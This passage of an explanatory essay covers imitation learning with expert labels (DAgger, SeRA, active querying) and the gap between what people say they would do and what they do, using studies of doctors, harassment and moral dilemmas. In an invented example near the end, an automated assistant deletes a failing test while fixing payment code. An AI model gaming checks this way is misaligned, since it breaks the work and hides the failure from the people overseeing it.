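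Training picks whichever direction has more labels. Demonstrations contain five lefts for every right on average, so a cloned learner eventually settles on "always left". But suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the first move slipped. The labels are left, right, right, so the learner goes right. Every later run also goes right and gets the same three labels from the expert, so the rights will always outnumber the lefts two to one, however many questions the expert answers.

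The chance of a bad start like this is 1 in 4 with one demonstration and about 1 in 2,400 with ten. The failure doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states DAgger has collected. "Always go right" is the best available policy on those states. A learner that could go left in one place and right in another would avoid the problem.

A second failure has the same cause. A simulated object has to reach a target, and it is four times heavier in one part of its world. The demonstrations stay in the light part, where a single linear rule can copy the expert. DAgger's learner strays into the heavy part, where the expert controls the object differently, and a single rule fitted to both parts matches the expert in neither.

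#### A newer test with a program as the expert

In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the robot arm's. They trained a robot to push objects aside until its gripper could reach one of them. The expert was a trained program that could see every object, while the learner's arm often blocked its camera.

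With 26,373 labels for each method, the learner trained only on the expert's runs succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, while the learner that also had labels from its own runs succeeded in 87.8%. The learner was a neural network with memory, so even a flexible learner can benefit from labels on its own runs when those labels are reliable.

This makes bad labels a more likely cause of the arm's poor results, but it doesn't prove they were. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' robot chose from 16 set movements instead of a continuous range. It also had less information than its expert, and the developers deliberately disturbed some of its training runs, so it probably had more mistakes to recover from.

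### Why the drone and the arm gave different results

The two results conflict less than they appear to because the studies made different comparisons. Ross and colleagues compared the drone with its own earlier versions, while Laskey and colleagues compared the arm with one trained on 40 extra demonstrations. The drone might also have done worse than one trained on extra demonstrations.

The learners were also very different. The drone's controller was a linear formula, which probably couldn't reproduce everything the pilot did. The grid-world results suggest that such a learner benefits most from having its own mistakes corrected. The arm's neural network had less to gain, so poor labels could more easily outweigh the benefit.

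The drone pilot's question was also easier to answer. The pilot gave one number, for how fast to move left or right, using the same joystick as for flying. For the arm, the students had to give two numbers, using a different device from the one they had used for their demonstrations. A drone heading for a tree mostly needs one hard turn, but an arm on the wrong side of a pile may have to back out and go around, and a single label captures only one step of that. The drone pilot also took over in the most dangerous states, so nobody had to label them.

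Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Labelling after the fact looks most promising when the learner is simple and the expert makes a simple choice with a familiar control. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) also gives the lack of feedback as a reason why this kind of labelling is hard. That lack matters more for steering angles than for answers people can work out by thinking, such as which file a programmer should open next.

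### Correcting people's labels

If people make consistent mistakes, a developer may be able to correct them. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to label twelve recorded drives in a simulator, using a steering wheel that had no effect on the car. A planning program worked out the best steering angle at each moment.

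People made errors in both how far they turned the wheel and when, in either direction. A neural network learned a short numerical description of each person's habits and used it to correct their labels, which improved them by 63% on a drive kept out of training. The descriptions correlated with both how far and when people turned, with a magnitude of about 0.7. They had no statistically reliable link with driving or gaming experience, although 34 people is a small sample for detecting one.

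In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car on corrected labels, which the 2021 experiment had not done. Each participant taught the car in three ways. It reached its goal more often when trained on corrected labels than when trained on ordinary DAgger labels or on demonstrations (p < .001 for both). This suggests that labelling errors cause much of DAgger's difficulty with human experts. The comparison with demonstrations is a little unfair, though, because the correction also uses knowledge from the planning program.

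A more basic difficulty for imitation is that the correction moves each label towards the program's answer, which may not be what the expert would have done. A careful driver who likes to leave extra room around obstacles could look like one who turns too far, and the correction would remove the caution. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one best solution, and give the example of a driver who prefers the scenic route. The method also needs practice cases with known right answers, which a developer doesn't have if the expert's judgement is the only standard.

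Another option is to help people label better. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot gave people feedback on how their teaching went wrong. Their teaching improved, and so did the robot's results on new tasks, though the evidence for the robot's improvement was weaker (p = .045).

### Labels from programs

A program avoids the drone pilot's problems with delay and feedback, but its answers can still be bad training data. In *VLX-Go* (2026), a robot used its camera to follow a moving target, and a program with extra information labelled the robot's own runs. In some cases the label was to speed up when nothing in the robot's view showed why. Training on these labels taught the robot to accelerate without visual evidence, which sharply increased collisions, so the developers filtered out such labels.

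Language models that act as teachers have a different problem. *Less is More* (2026) describes how a teacher's token probabilities can become less useful as the student's text moves away from what the teacher would have written. It measures this as

Δ(t) = A(x) − A(x | y),

where A(x) is the teacher's accuracy on problem x when it starts from scratch, and A(x | y) is its accuracy when it has to continue from y, the student's text up to point t. If a teacher solves 86% of problems alone but only 70% after the student's first 200 tokens, the gap is 16 points.

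*O²PD* (2026) tested this with a teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of maths problems alone and a student that solved 73.8%. The more of the student's text the teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right answer. According to *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), this decline happens when the student's attempt is going to fail. On attempts that ended correctly, the teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose. The paper's method therefore trains on all of a successful attempt but only the beginning of a failed one.

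Even when the teacher's success rate is lower, its labels can accurately show what it would do, including where it would fail. But such labels can teach the student little about recovery. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) deals with this by first training the teacher to reach right answers from the student's unfinished attempts, which improved the student's average results. The student then learns from a changed expert, so this method only makes sense if the developer wants correct answers more than a copy of the original expert.

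### Labels from later versions of the learner

A developer can also reuse the many hours when a robot works and nobody corrects it. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, have the learner itself label these recordings, once it has learned from more corrections. Their method, called SeRA, works like this:

1. The robot works while a teacher takes over from time to time. The system stores the teacher's corrections, along with the robot's own unlabelled actions.
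2. Training on the corrections produces a series of saved versions of the learner, called checkpoints.
3. Later checkpoints propose new actions for the unlabelled moments in older recordings.
4. The system accepts the latest proposal only if at least ten later checkpoints are available and their proposals are close together.
5. The learner trains towards a range of actions around each accepted proposal, because the proposal itself may be slightly wrong.

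No person produces these new labels. In the simulated tests, the teacher who made the corrections was a program too, and its actions were always optimal. The table shows success rates on two of the simulated tasks when all versions trained on the same recordings:

| Version | Square | ThreePiece |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| No new labels | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| New labels copied almost exactly | 59.4% | 36.3% |
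| New labels without the agreement check | 31.4% | 9.5% |

Good automatic labels added only two or three points on these tasks, while unchecked ones ruined the policy. Li and colleagues suggest that a checkpoint trained on a mistaken label can produce more labels with the same mistake. These figures show what happens when a learner's own mistakes go back into its training data, not how much damage inconsistent human labels would do.

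Treating the teacher's silence as approval didn't work well either. In the same tests, a method that copied all of the robot's uncorrected actions succeeded on Square 76.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for one that learned only from complete stretches of correction.

Li and colleagues also trained a real robot to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, with a person making the corrections. The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with the new labels and 12 of 20 without them. The difference of four attempts is encouraging but could be luck.

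Checkpoints can all agree on a wrong label because they learned from the same corrections. They can extend those corrections to similar situations, but they have no information about what the teacher would do in quite different ones. SeRA drops the moments on which its checkpoints disagree. Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could use those moments to decide when to ask a person.

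## Whether people do what they say they would do

Some of the bad labels in the robot-arm experiment may have come from people who knew what they would do but entered it badly. A better interface would fix that, but it would not help with people who sincerely say they would do one thing and then do another. Economists and psychologists call a systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do *hypothetical bias*.

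Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. Researchers describe a situation to people and ask what they would do, then put the same people, or others like them, into the real situation.

### Doctors and unannounced patients

Doctors are the closest match to an expert who answers questions for a developer. Researchers give them a written case, called a *vignette*, and ask how they would treat the patient. To check the answers, the researchers send an actor to the doctor's clinic, pretending to have the same complaint. The doctor doesn't know which patient is the actor. Right after the visit, the actor records what the doctor did.

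In the United States, what doctors said they would do closely matched what they did. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), 20 doctors at two veterans' hospitals each handled eight cases, both as written vignettes and with actors playing the patients. The researchers scored both against the same list of things a good doctor should do. The doctors did 76.2% of them with the actors and listed 71.0% in the vignettes. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* repeated the comparison for preventive care, such as vaccinations, with 71 doctors and 480 visits, and found scores of 57% with actors and 54% in vignettes.

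In both studies, the doctors' medical records of the visits, at 65.6% and 46%, were further from the truth than the vignettes. The University of California, San Francisco (2004) reports the same ranking in a study of 116 doctors. Experts' records can therefore be less accurate than their hypothetical answers if they don't write down everything they did.

These scores are averages, but a learner copies individual answers. If a doctor asks about smoking only in the vignette and checks blood pressure only in the clinic, the vignette and clinic scores are the same, but both vignette answers are wrong labels for what the doctor does in the clinic.

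The results from rural India are very different. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, studied 340 practitioners in Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Each answered one vignette about a child with diarrhoea and another about a child with pneumonia. Within two months, an actor visited, playing the father of a child with one of the two illnesses, chosen at random. The actor came without a child, as parents in India often do.

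The child with diarrhoea needed oral rehydration salts, drunk in water to prevent dehydration, and the child with pneumonia needed antibiotics.

| | In the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: offered the salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Diarrhoea: offered potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Diarrhoea: asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |
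| Pneumonia: offered drugs but no antibiotics | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Pneumonia: prescribed the correct drugs | 8.8% | 13.0% |

Studies of tuberculosis found similar differences. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of the vignettes correctly, but only about 36% of the visits from actors reporting the same symptoms. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes a study in Delhi where doctors were 62 percentage points more likely to order a chest X-ray or sputum test in a vignette than for an actor. The researchers presented the vignettes weeks after the visits, so answering them can't have changed how the doctors treated the actors.

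Researchers call this difference the *know-do gap*. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, it appears in most studies that use this method.

It is unclear why the American doctors had almost no gap. They worked in hospital clinics, while most of the practitioners in Bihar were in private practice and about half sold drugs themselves. Nearly all the practitioners in Bihar said they treated diarrhoea, so lack of experience doesn't explain the difference, and experts can misdescribe what they do even in situations they handle regularly.

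### Ignorance and failure to act

A practitioner may give the wrong treatment because they don't know the right one, or because they know it but don't use it. If vignette answers show what practitioners know, comparing those answers with what practitioners do in visits helps to separate the two causes.

In Bihar, 82.6% of practitioners failed to offer the salts to the actor, but only 27.6% failed to recommend them in the vignette. Even if everyone who left them out of the vignette also failed with the actor, ignorance would explain only about a third of the failures, and the rest would come from practitioners who recommended the salts when asked. This assumes that the practitioners who saw the diarrhoea actor had answered the vignette much like the rest, which is reasonable because the researchers assigned the actors at random.

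For pneumonia, the gap was small because practitioners also did poorly in the vignette, where only 8.8% prescribed the correct drugs. A small gap therefore shows that an expert's answers are honest, but the answers may still be poor.

A practitioner can also know one part of a treatment and not another. In the diarrhoea vignette, 65% of practitioners recommended oral rehydration salts together with antibiotics the child didn't need, and only 3.5% gave a fully correct answer.

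Wagner and colleagues, in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea in India?*, sent actors to 2,282 private providers to find out why providers don't prescribe the salts. They tested three possible reasons: providers think patients don't want the salts, earn more from other drugs, or have run out. When the actor expressed a preference for the salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. They estimate that providers' beliefs about what patients want explain 42% of the failure to prescribe, compared with 6% for shortages and 5% for profit.

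A vignette has no real parent who might be disappointed, so a practitioner can give the textbook answer without thinking about what the parent wants. The parent's wishes are specific enough that a developer could have included them in the question, but only if the developer knew they mattered.

### Harassment and racism

Some of the largest differences between what people say they would do and what they do occur in social situations. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them three sexual questions, such as whether people found them desirable. The women wrote down how they would respond and feel.

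In a second study, 50 women came to what they believed was a real interview for a job as a research assistant. A male interviewer asked half of them the same three questions. He asked the other half equally surprising but non-sexual questions, such as whether people found them morbid.

| Response to the sexual questions | Imagined (197 women) | Real (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
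| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Report the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Ask why he asked, but still answer | 15% | 36% |
| Ignore the problem and just answer | 32% | 52% |

Most of the women who asked why waited until the end of the interview, when he invited questions.

The two groups were not perfectly matched, since the women in the real interview varied more in age and had applied for a job. The interview group was also small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. If 20% of women in this position would refuse, the probability that none of 25 did would be less than half a percent.

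Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009) found a similar mismatch in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*. A white actor made a racist remark about a black actor who had just left the room. Some participants were in the room, while others read about the scene or watched a video of it and predicted how they would react. Those predicting expected to be very upset and to avoid choosing the speaker as a partner for a later task. Those in the room showed little distress and were more willing to work with him.

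National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out that nobody asked the people in the room to confront the speaker. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react unprompted than of what they would do if someone asked for their help. A review by Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), *Confronting intergroup bias*, concludes that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

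### Imagined and real harm

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people would let someone else suffer for money. Each of 20 participants got £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop an electric shock to another volunteer. At the end, they kept what was left, multiplied by a random number up to ten. The supposed volunteer was an actor, and the participants watched recordings of real shocks that they believed were live.

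The participants in the experiment kept £12.52 of the £20 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

Part of this difference may come from the format. In the written version, participants answered one question, whether to spend the £20 or keep it. In the real version, participants chose an amount 20 times, which made it easy to keep a little.

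People also failed to predict which way the difference would go. Of 88 others who heard about the experiment, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

#### Mice and trolleys

Hypothetical answers don't always make people look better than they are. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) studied choices between harming one individual and letting several be harmed. The best-known example is the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

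Their 208 participants first answered several written dilemmas of this kind. Some then faced a machine connected to two cages. After 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock one mouse in the other cage instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. The other participants read about the same choice and said what they would do.

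In the written version, 66% said they would press the button, but 84% pressed it in the real one. People were therefore more willing to act than their answers suggested, whereas the women in the job interview were less willing.

The participants' earlier answers about trolleys and similar cases did not predict who would press the button. This is the more disputed result:

- Plunkett and Greene (2019) object that the analysis treated people's ratings of the two options separately. When they used the difference between the ratings, they found a weak link that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .077).
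- Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to an electric shock. Somebody might sacrifice one mouse but not one person, whether or not the choice is real.

Neither objection affects the comparison between 66% and 84%, because both groups were making choices about mice. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) offer a simpler explanation of the difference, which is that the real situation may make people more willing to act without changing how they reason about right and wrong. Either way, a developer collecting labels would get an inaccurate answer.

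A newer experiment used human victims. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. They had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, according to Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. This time, the answers did predict their choices, though another version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, describes the relationship as only moderate.

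Each participant made the real choice twice. The options were the same the second time, but somebody had already been hurt, and about a third of participants changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. So an answer that is accurate for a situation without its history can be the wrong label when the same situation comes up later in a run.

### Where stated choices match real ones

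Some Swiss towns used to vote on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Before each vote, people received a leaflet describing the applicants. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, changed an applicant's chances in these votes and in a survey where people from the same population judged invented applicants. The most accurate version of the survey showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of those from the real votes.

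This is strong evidence that hypothetical questions can work, but it comes from an unusually favourable case. The real voters were deciding about strangers from written descriptions, so the survey could give people nearly the same information in nearly the same form. A drone pilot or a doctor relies on much information that a written description leaves out. The survey also predicted the effect of each characteristic across many voters, which is easier than predicting one person's decision.

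Hypothetical bias is also fairly small for shopping. *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by about 21% on average, so someone who says they would pay £12.10 would pay about £10. A developer could correct a steady error like this by dividing the stated price by 1.21. That doesn't work when the answer and the action are different choices, as when a practitioner says they would give salts but gives antibiotics.

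### What hypothetical questions leave out

#### Details of the situation

FeldmanHall and colleagues ran a second study to find out why their two groups had behaved so differently. They tested three more versions, all with imaginary money and shocks:

1. 63 people read a longer description of the experiment.
2. 18 people played all 20 rounds on a computer.
3. 15 people did the same after meeting the other volunteer and feeling a mild sample shock.

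People kept more money in each version than in the one before, and in the third they kept about as much as when everything was real. Versions 2 and 3 had the same 20 rounds, so the increase between them came from meeting the person and feeling the shock, not from the format.

#### Stakes

The third version also suggests that imaginary stakes matter less than missing details, since people behaved realistically with no money to win. But groups of 15 and 20 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect. *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, a review on this question, lists real consequences among the factors that make stated decisions closer to real ones.

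The stakes probably mattered in the job interview. Women who only imagined refusing to answer had no job to lose, and a description of the job may not have made them want it.

#### Emotion

Women in the harassment study who imagined the interview overestimated their anger and underestimated their fear. Of these women, 27% expected to be angry and 2% to be afraid, but in the real interview, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Women who were more afraid in the real interview were less likely to confront the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger had almost no relationship with confronting him (0.05). Among the women who imagined the interview, those who expected more anger were more likely to predict that they would confront him (0.23), so their predictions followed from a feeling that few would have had.

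*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* links such errors to the "hot/cold empathy gap", in which people in a calm state misjudge how an emotional state will affect their choices. People can also overestimate how strongly they will feel, as they did in the racism experiment. Dunn suggests in Medical News Today that the participants may have calmed themselves by treating the remark as a joke.

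#### Time pressure

A doctor can spend longer thinking about a vignette than about a patient in a busy clinic. In Bihar, consultations about diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes on average. For every ten extra hours practitioners worked per week, the share of essential questions they asked the actor was 2 to 3 percentage points lower. Overwork might explain this, but practitioners who work long hours may also differ in other ways.

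The evidence from moral dilemmas is weaker still. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment with over 1,400 people in which time pressure did not affect their choices. Time pressure probably matters more for tasks like driving, where people need time to take in a changing scene, than for choosing between two options already spelled out.

#### What people think they should do

People may also report what they believe is right instead of what they would do. The review of stated and real decisions found that the two are more consistent when people are asked what they would do rather than what someone else should do.

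Better wording is not enough, though. Woodzicka and LaFrance told the women to write how they would react, not how they should, yet 68% still predicted that they would refuse, which none of the real applicants did. The women may have been following the instruction as well as they could. If people believe that they usually do the right thing, they will give the same answer whether they are asked what they would do or what they should do.

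Even a person's account of what they have just done can be wrong. In Bihar, 12.6% of practitioners said at the end of the diarrhoea vignette that they hadn't prescribed antibiotics when they had. Some may have denied it because they knew they shouldn't have prescribed them, while others may not have known that the drug was an antibiotic.

### Which action to imitate

When what experts say they would do differs from what they do, their answers can be better to train a system on, even though they counted as errors in the comparison so far. For a system that advises parents in Bihar, the practitioners' answers would be much better training data than their practice, because they actually recommended harmful drugs without salts 72% of the time. The same could be true when physicians write answers for chatbots.

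This objection is right about the salts, but if the labels are hypothetical answers, DAgger trains the learner to do what the expert says, whether or not the expert does it. The method works just as well formally, though developers imitate experts because they have seen what happens when the experts act. A pilot has flown through the forest, and a doctor has treated patients. Perhaps nobody has ever carried out a whole task by following the expert's hypothetical answers, in which case nobody knows how well that would go.

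A stated action is the better one to copy when all of these are true:

- Evidence other than the expert's own opinion shows that it is better.
- The expert's reason for not doing it doesn't apply to the learner.
- It is possible in the situations where the learner will work.

The salts meet all three conditions fairly well. World Health Organization guidelines recommend them, and they are widely available. An AI system doesn't earn money by selling antibiotics or get tired after a long day. It could wrongly assume that parents don't want the salts, but only if it learned to from its training data, and it could ask the parents.

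Each condition has to hold for the particular action, not just for the expert's answers in general. Most of the practitioners who recommended the salts also recommended unnecessary antibiotics, so a developer who copied their full answers would fix the mistake about the salts but keep the one about antibiotics.

#### When the stated action is worse

An expert's answer to a hypothetical question can be correct but useless in practice if the question leaves out something important. Suppose a village doctor says they would send a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray, but the nearest machine is a day's journey away. In the clinic, the doctor knows that this patient can't afford the trip and arranges a sputum test instead. A learner trained on the doctor's answer would recommend the X-ray and might leave the patient with no test. The sputum test would look like a failure to follow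 the guidelines, even though the doctor chose it because the patient couldn't afford to travel.

The harassment study shows the same problem with real data. An assistant trained on the imagined answers would often tell a job applicant to refuse the question or walk out. Woodzicka and LaFrance note that either response would have ended her chance of getting the job. More than a third of the real applicants politely asked the interviewer why he had asked the question, which challenged him without taking that risk. Far fewer women had imagined asking him this while still answering the question, so copying only the imagined answers would lose some of the skill in the real ones.

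But the real response isn't necessarily better either, because fear kept some women from objecting when they might have preferred to. A developer could ask women who have been through such an interview what they would now advise. They know from experience the drawbacks of speaking up or staying silent, which the women who only imagined the interview had to guess.

Sometimes there is no independent standard. People disagree about whether it is right to shock one mouse to spare five, so a developer can't treat either the 66% or the 84% as a mistake to correct. If the system is meant to reflect one person's judgement, the developer can show that person both their answer and their action and ask which they stand by. If the aim is to predict what people will do, for example to estimate how many clinics will run short of antibiotics, the real action is always the right one to learn.

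#### Mixing the two

A developer who combines ordinary demonstrations with hypothetical answers may be mixing two different patterns of behavior without noticing. If half of the training data came from real consultations in Bihar and half from vignettes, a learner that couldn't tell them apart would offer the salts about 45% of the time, which matches neither what the practitioners do nor what they say they would do.

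A more capable learner might tell the demonstrations apart from the hypothetical answers, which could be worse. The demonstrations cover situations the expert reached, whereas the hypothetical answers cover those the learner reached. The learner could then learn to skip the salts when a consultation is going normally and offer them only after it has made a mistake. Every label would accurately record what the expert did or said, but the learner would still behave in a way that no practitioner intended.

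To avoid this, the developer has to choose either the stated action or the real one as the target and use it throughout. If the stated action is better, the expert also needs to review their own demonstrations and say what they should have done. If the real action is the target, the hypothetical answers have to match it as closely as possible, and the developer should replace those that don't with enacted answers.

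## Writing the question and checking the answers

To check whether an expert's hypothetical answers match what they would really do, a developer has to compare some of those answers with what the expert does when actually in the situation. The developer first has to choose which situations to ask about, describe them and word the question carefully, because a bad question can make an honest expert look unreliable.

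### Choosing the states

In DAgger, the expert says what to do in every state the learner reaches, and many of the answers teach the learner nothing. *Active imitation learning* methods select which states to ask the expert about, usually to keep the number of answers as small as possible.

In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) show how the choice of which states to ask about can go wrong, using a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright for 1,000 steps. Once the bicycle has tipped too far, no action can save it, and after it falls it stays on the ground for the rest of the run, so an expert's answer about those states is useless. When Judah and colleagues picked from all possible states, either at random or by how unsure the learner was, almost every question was about a bicycle that had fallen or was certain to fall.

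Their own method, RAIL-DA, needs a simulator and works like this:

1. Train five versions of the learner, each on a different random sample of the answers so far.
2. Run all five in the simulator and pool the states they reach.
3. Score each state by how much the versions disagree about the right action, multiplied by how common similar states are in the pool.
4. Ask the expert about the state with the highest score, add the answer to the data, and start again.

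The multiplication in step 3 gives little weight to a strange state that only one bad version reaches. The learner matched the expert on the bicycle after just over 50 answers. Updating after every answer was important, because when the method asked 100 questions between updates, the learner learned very little from the first 100. The early versions crashed at once, so most of those questions were about crashes. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, RAIL-DA needed 30 to 35 answers, compared with about 100 when the expert labelled every state along their own path.

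In a driving simulator, choosing which situations to ask about by uncertainty alone worked about as well as RAIL-DA, because the learner could learn from nearly every traffic situation. RAIL-DA's extra care is therefore useful mainly in tasks with many hopeless states. The experts in the bicycle, pole and driving tasks were programs, so it didn't matter if they had to wait while the learner retrained. With people, it may be more practical to send a small batch of questions to several experts at once.

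The choice of action can still matter in a bad state. For example, a driver who can't avoid a crash can still brake and hit the wall more slowly. A developer should drop a state only if the choice of action no longer affects the outcome, which they can test by trying several actions in a simulator.

Sometimes the expert can't solve the problem either. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to operate websites, with GPT-4o as its teacher. After each failure, the system looks up similar past failures and calls the teacher only if it usually solved those, or if there are too few to judge. On a set of 125 tasks, this check reduced calls from 87 to about 70 with one training method, while the small model's successes went from 37.5 to 38. With another method, calls fell from about 76 to 56 and successes from 44.5 to 42. The teacher could solve only 84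 of the tasks, so there were many useless calls to avoid. A developer with human experts could keep a similar record of which failures the experts were able to solve.

#### Not asking the same thing twice

The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* skips states that resemble ones the expert has already labelled. It measures how new a state is by the distance to its fifth-nearest labelled state. It sets the cutoff with *conformal prediction*, which ranks scores from a trial run and takes a chosen point in the ranking. The developer picks a share α, and the cutoff is the distance that this share of the first learner's states exceeds. After each later run, the method asks the expert only about states beyond the cutoff.

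In the main tests, α was between 0.93 and 0.95, so nearly all of the first learner's states counted as new. The method needs fewer answers later, because the cutoff stays fixed while the labelled states accumulate. On a simulated double pendulum, it used up to 96% fewer answers than DAgger and 65% fewer than the next best method.

The comparison with DAgger slightly favours the new method, because DAgger kept labelling every state after it had reached the expert's level. To reach that level, DAgger needed about 2,320 answers and the new method about 250 (89% fewer), averaged over the five sizes of starting dataset. For a robot arm pushing an object, the figures were 488 and 219 (55% fewer). With a hopping robot, the new method used a third more answers in total than ThriftyDAgger. The expert in that task often fell over too, so being close to the expert's data did not mean that the robot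 was safe.

Here too, the experts were trained models. The formal guarantee about the share of new states assumes that the learner doesn't change, but it does. Distance is also harder to measure between conversations than between the angles of a pendulum. States in which the bicycle has fallen count as new until the expert has labelled a few of them. It therefore makes sense to drop the hopeless states first, then the near-duplicates, and ask about the remaining states that the learner reaches often and is unsure about.

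In a simulation of people comparing outcomes, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that noisier answers increased both the number of questions needed and the benefit of choosing the questions well. In one test, choosing well saved 545 questions, or about 18 hours at two minutes each.

### Describing the state

Experts fill any gap in the description with an assumption, and different experts may assume different things. A written description needs at least:

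- *The history.* List what happened in order, and mark which actions the learner chose. An expert who thinks a colleague took those steps may suppose that the colleague had a good reason, which is the same mistake as self-delusion.
- *What the expert may know.* Include the hidden fact for counterfactual teaching, and leave it out if the answers should show how to search for it.
- *The expert's role.* Say what authority and tools they have. A doctor who can order a scan will answer differently from one who can't.
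- *The time limit.* Say how long they would have to act, and enforce it if the real decision is a quick one.
- *The stakes.* Say who gains or loses, how much, and whether anyone can undo the action.

The developer also has to include the details the expert relies on in this kind of work. Experts often can't list these details when asked directly, so researchers have developed interview methods, known as *knowledge elicitation*, to find them.

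The critical decision method is one of the best-known interview methods. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe it as suited to work with high time pressure and changing conditions. According to *Critical Decision Method*, on Gary Klein's website, it came out of a 1988 project with fire commanders. The interviewer picks a real, unusual incident that the expert handled and goes through it several times, asking which cues mattered, how the expert told similar situations apart, and what seemed typical.

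If a programmer describing how they once found a fault mentions that they first checked which files had changed that morning, the developer can include recent changes in every description. Unusual incidents are good to ask about because they are the closest an expert's own experience comes to the trouble a learner gets into. The interview is less useful as a source of labels, since people misremember what they did, as some practitioners in Bihar did minutes after answering a vignette. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents differently, by turning interviews into written records that agents look up while they work.

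An expert may explain more to a good interviewer than on a blank form. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that experts writing alone skip the steps they find obvious. They compared 20 explanations from a conversation between an expert and a questioner with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three AI models rated how natural the reasoning was, and the conversational explanations averaged 4.80 while the solo ones averaged 1.30. This is weak evidence, because Zou and Xu were the two participants and a transcribed conversation is bound to sound more natural. The ratings also don't show whether either kind of explanation matches how the expert acts.

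### Wording the question

Here is an invented question for a software engineer:

> You are on call for an online shop. At 2:10 an automated assistant started work on a fault that stops some customers from paying. It changed the payment code, and when a test kept failing, it deleted the test. You have its full log. It is now 2:40, and you take over the project as it stands, with the same access the assistant had. The shop is losing about £200 a minute. What do you do next?

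If asked "What would you do?", the engineer might answer, "Put the test back and run it." If asked "What should be done?", they might say that a colleague should review any change to the payment code, which is company policy but rarely happens during an emergency. If asked "What should this system do?", they might say that it should stop and call a person, because they trust their own judgement but not the system's.

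All three answers can be honest, but only the first is an action the expert would take. Mixing all three in one dataset causes the same problem as mixing stated and real actions. A developer who wants the system to call for help should collect answers to that question separately and train on them deliberately.

It may help to ask all three questions every time and label the answers clearly. If experts have a separate place to say that the assistant should have stopped, they are probably less likely to say it in the answer about themselves. But clear wording can't make people predict their own behavior correctly, as the women who imagined the job interview showed.

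#### Letting the expert decline

An expert who has to name an action will name one even when they are guessing. The form should therefore allow two other answers.

The first is "I cannot tell", followed by a request to say what is missing. If several engineers want to see the error messages, the developer should add them and ask again. *Missing Bridges* (2026) describes a learner that asks for demonstrations connecting one situation to another. When the expert finds no workable route, the method adds nothing to the data and does not repeat the request.

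The second is "I would not be here." This is often true, since the engineer would never have deleted the test, but it doesn't tell the learner what to do next. The developer can then ask, "Someone has just handed you the project in this condition. What now?" Sometimes the expert means that the situation is impossible, and then the description probably contains a mistake.

Dropping a question leaves the learner without training for the state it describes. If the learner reaches that state often, the developer needs to have an expert take over there or have the learner stop and hand over control.

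### Comparing answers with actions

The check requires states where the developer can put an expert in control, such as saved copies of a software project. These should be a random sample of the states the questions cover. If the developer picks easy ones, the answers will look better than they are.

Experts don't always agree even when all of them are in control, so the developer needs to measure that too. Suppose the developer of a coding assistant runs the check on engineers, with these invented results:

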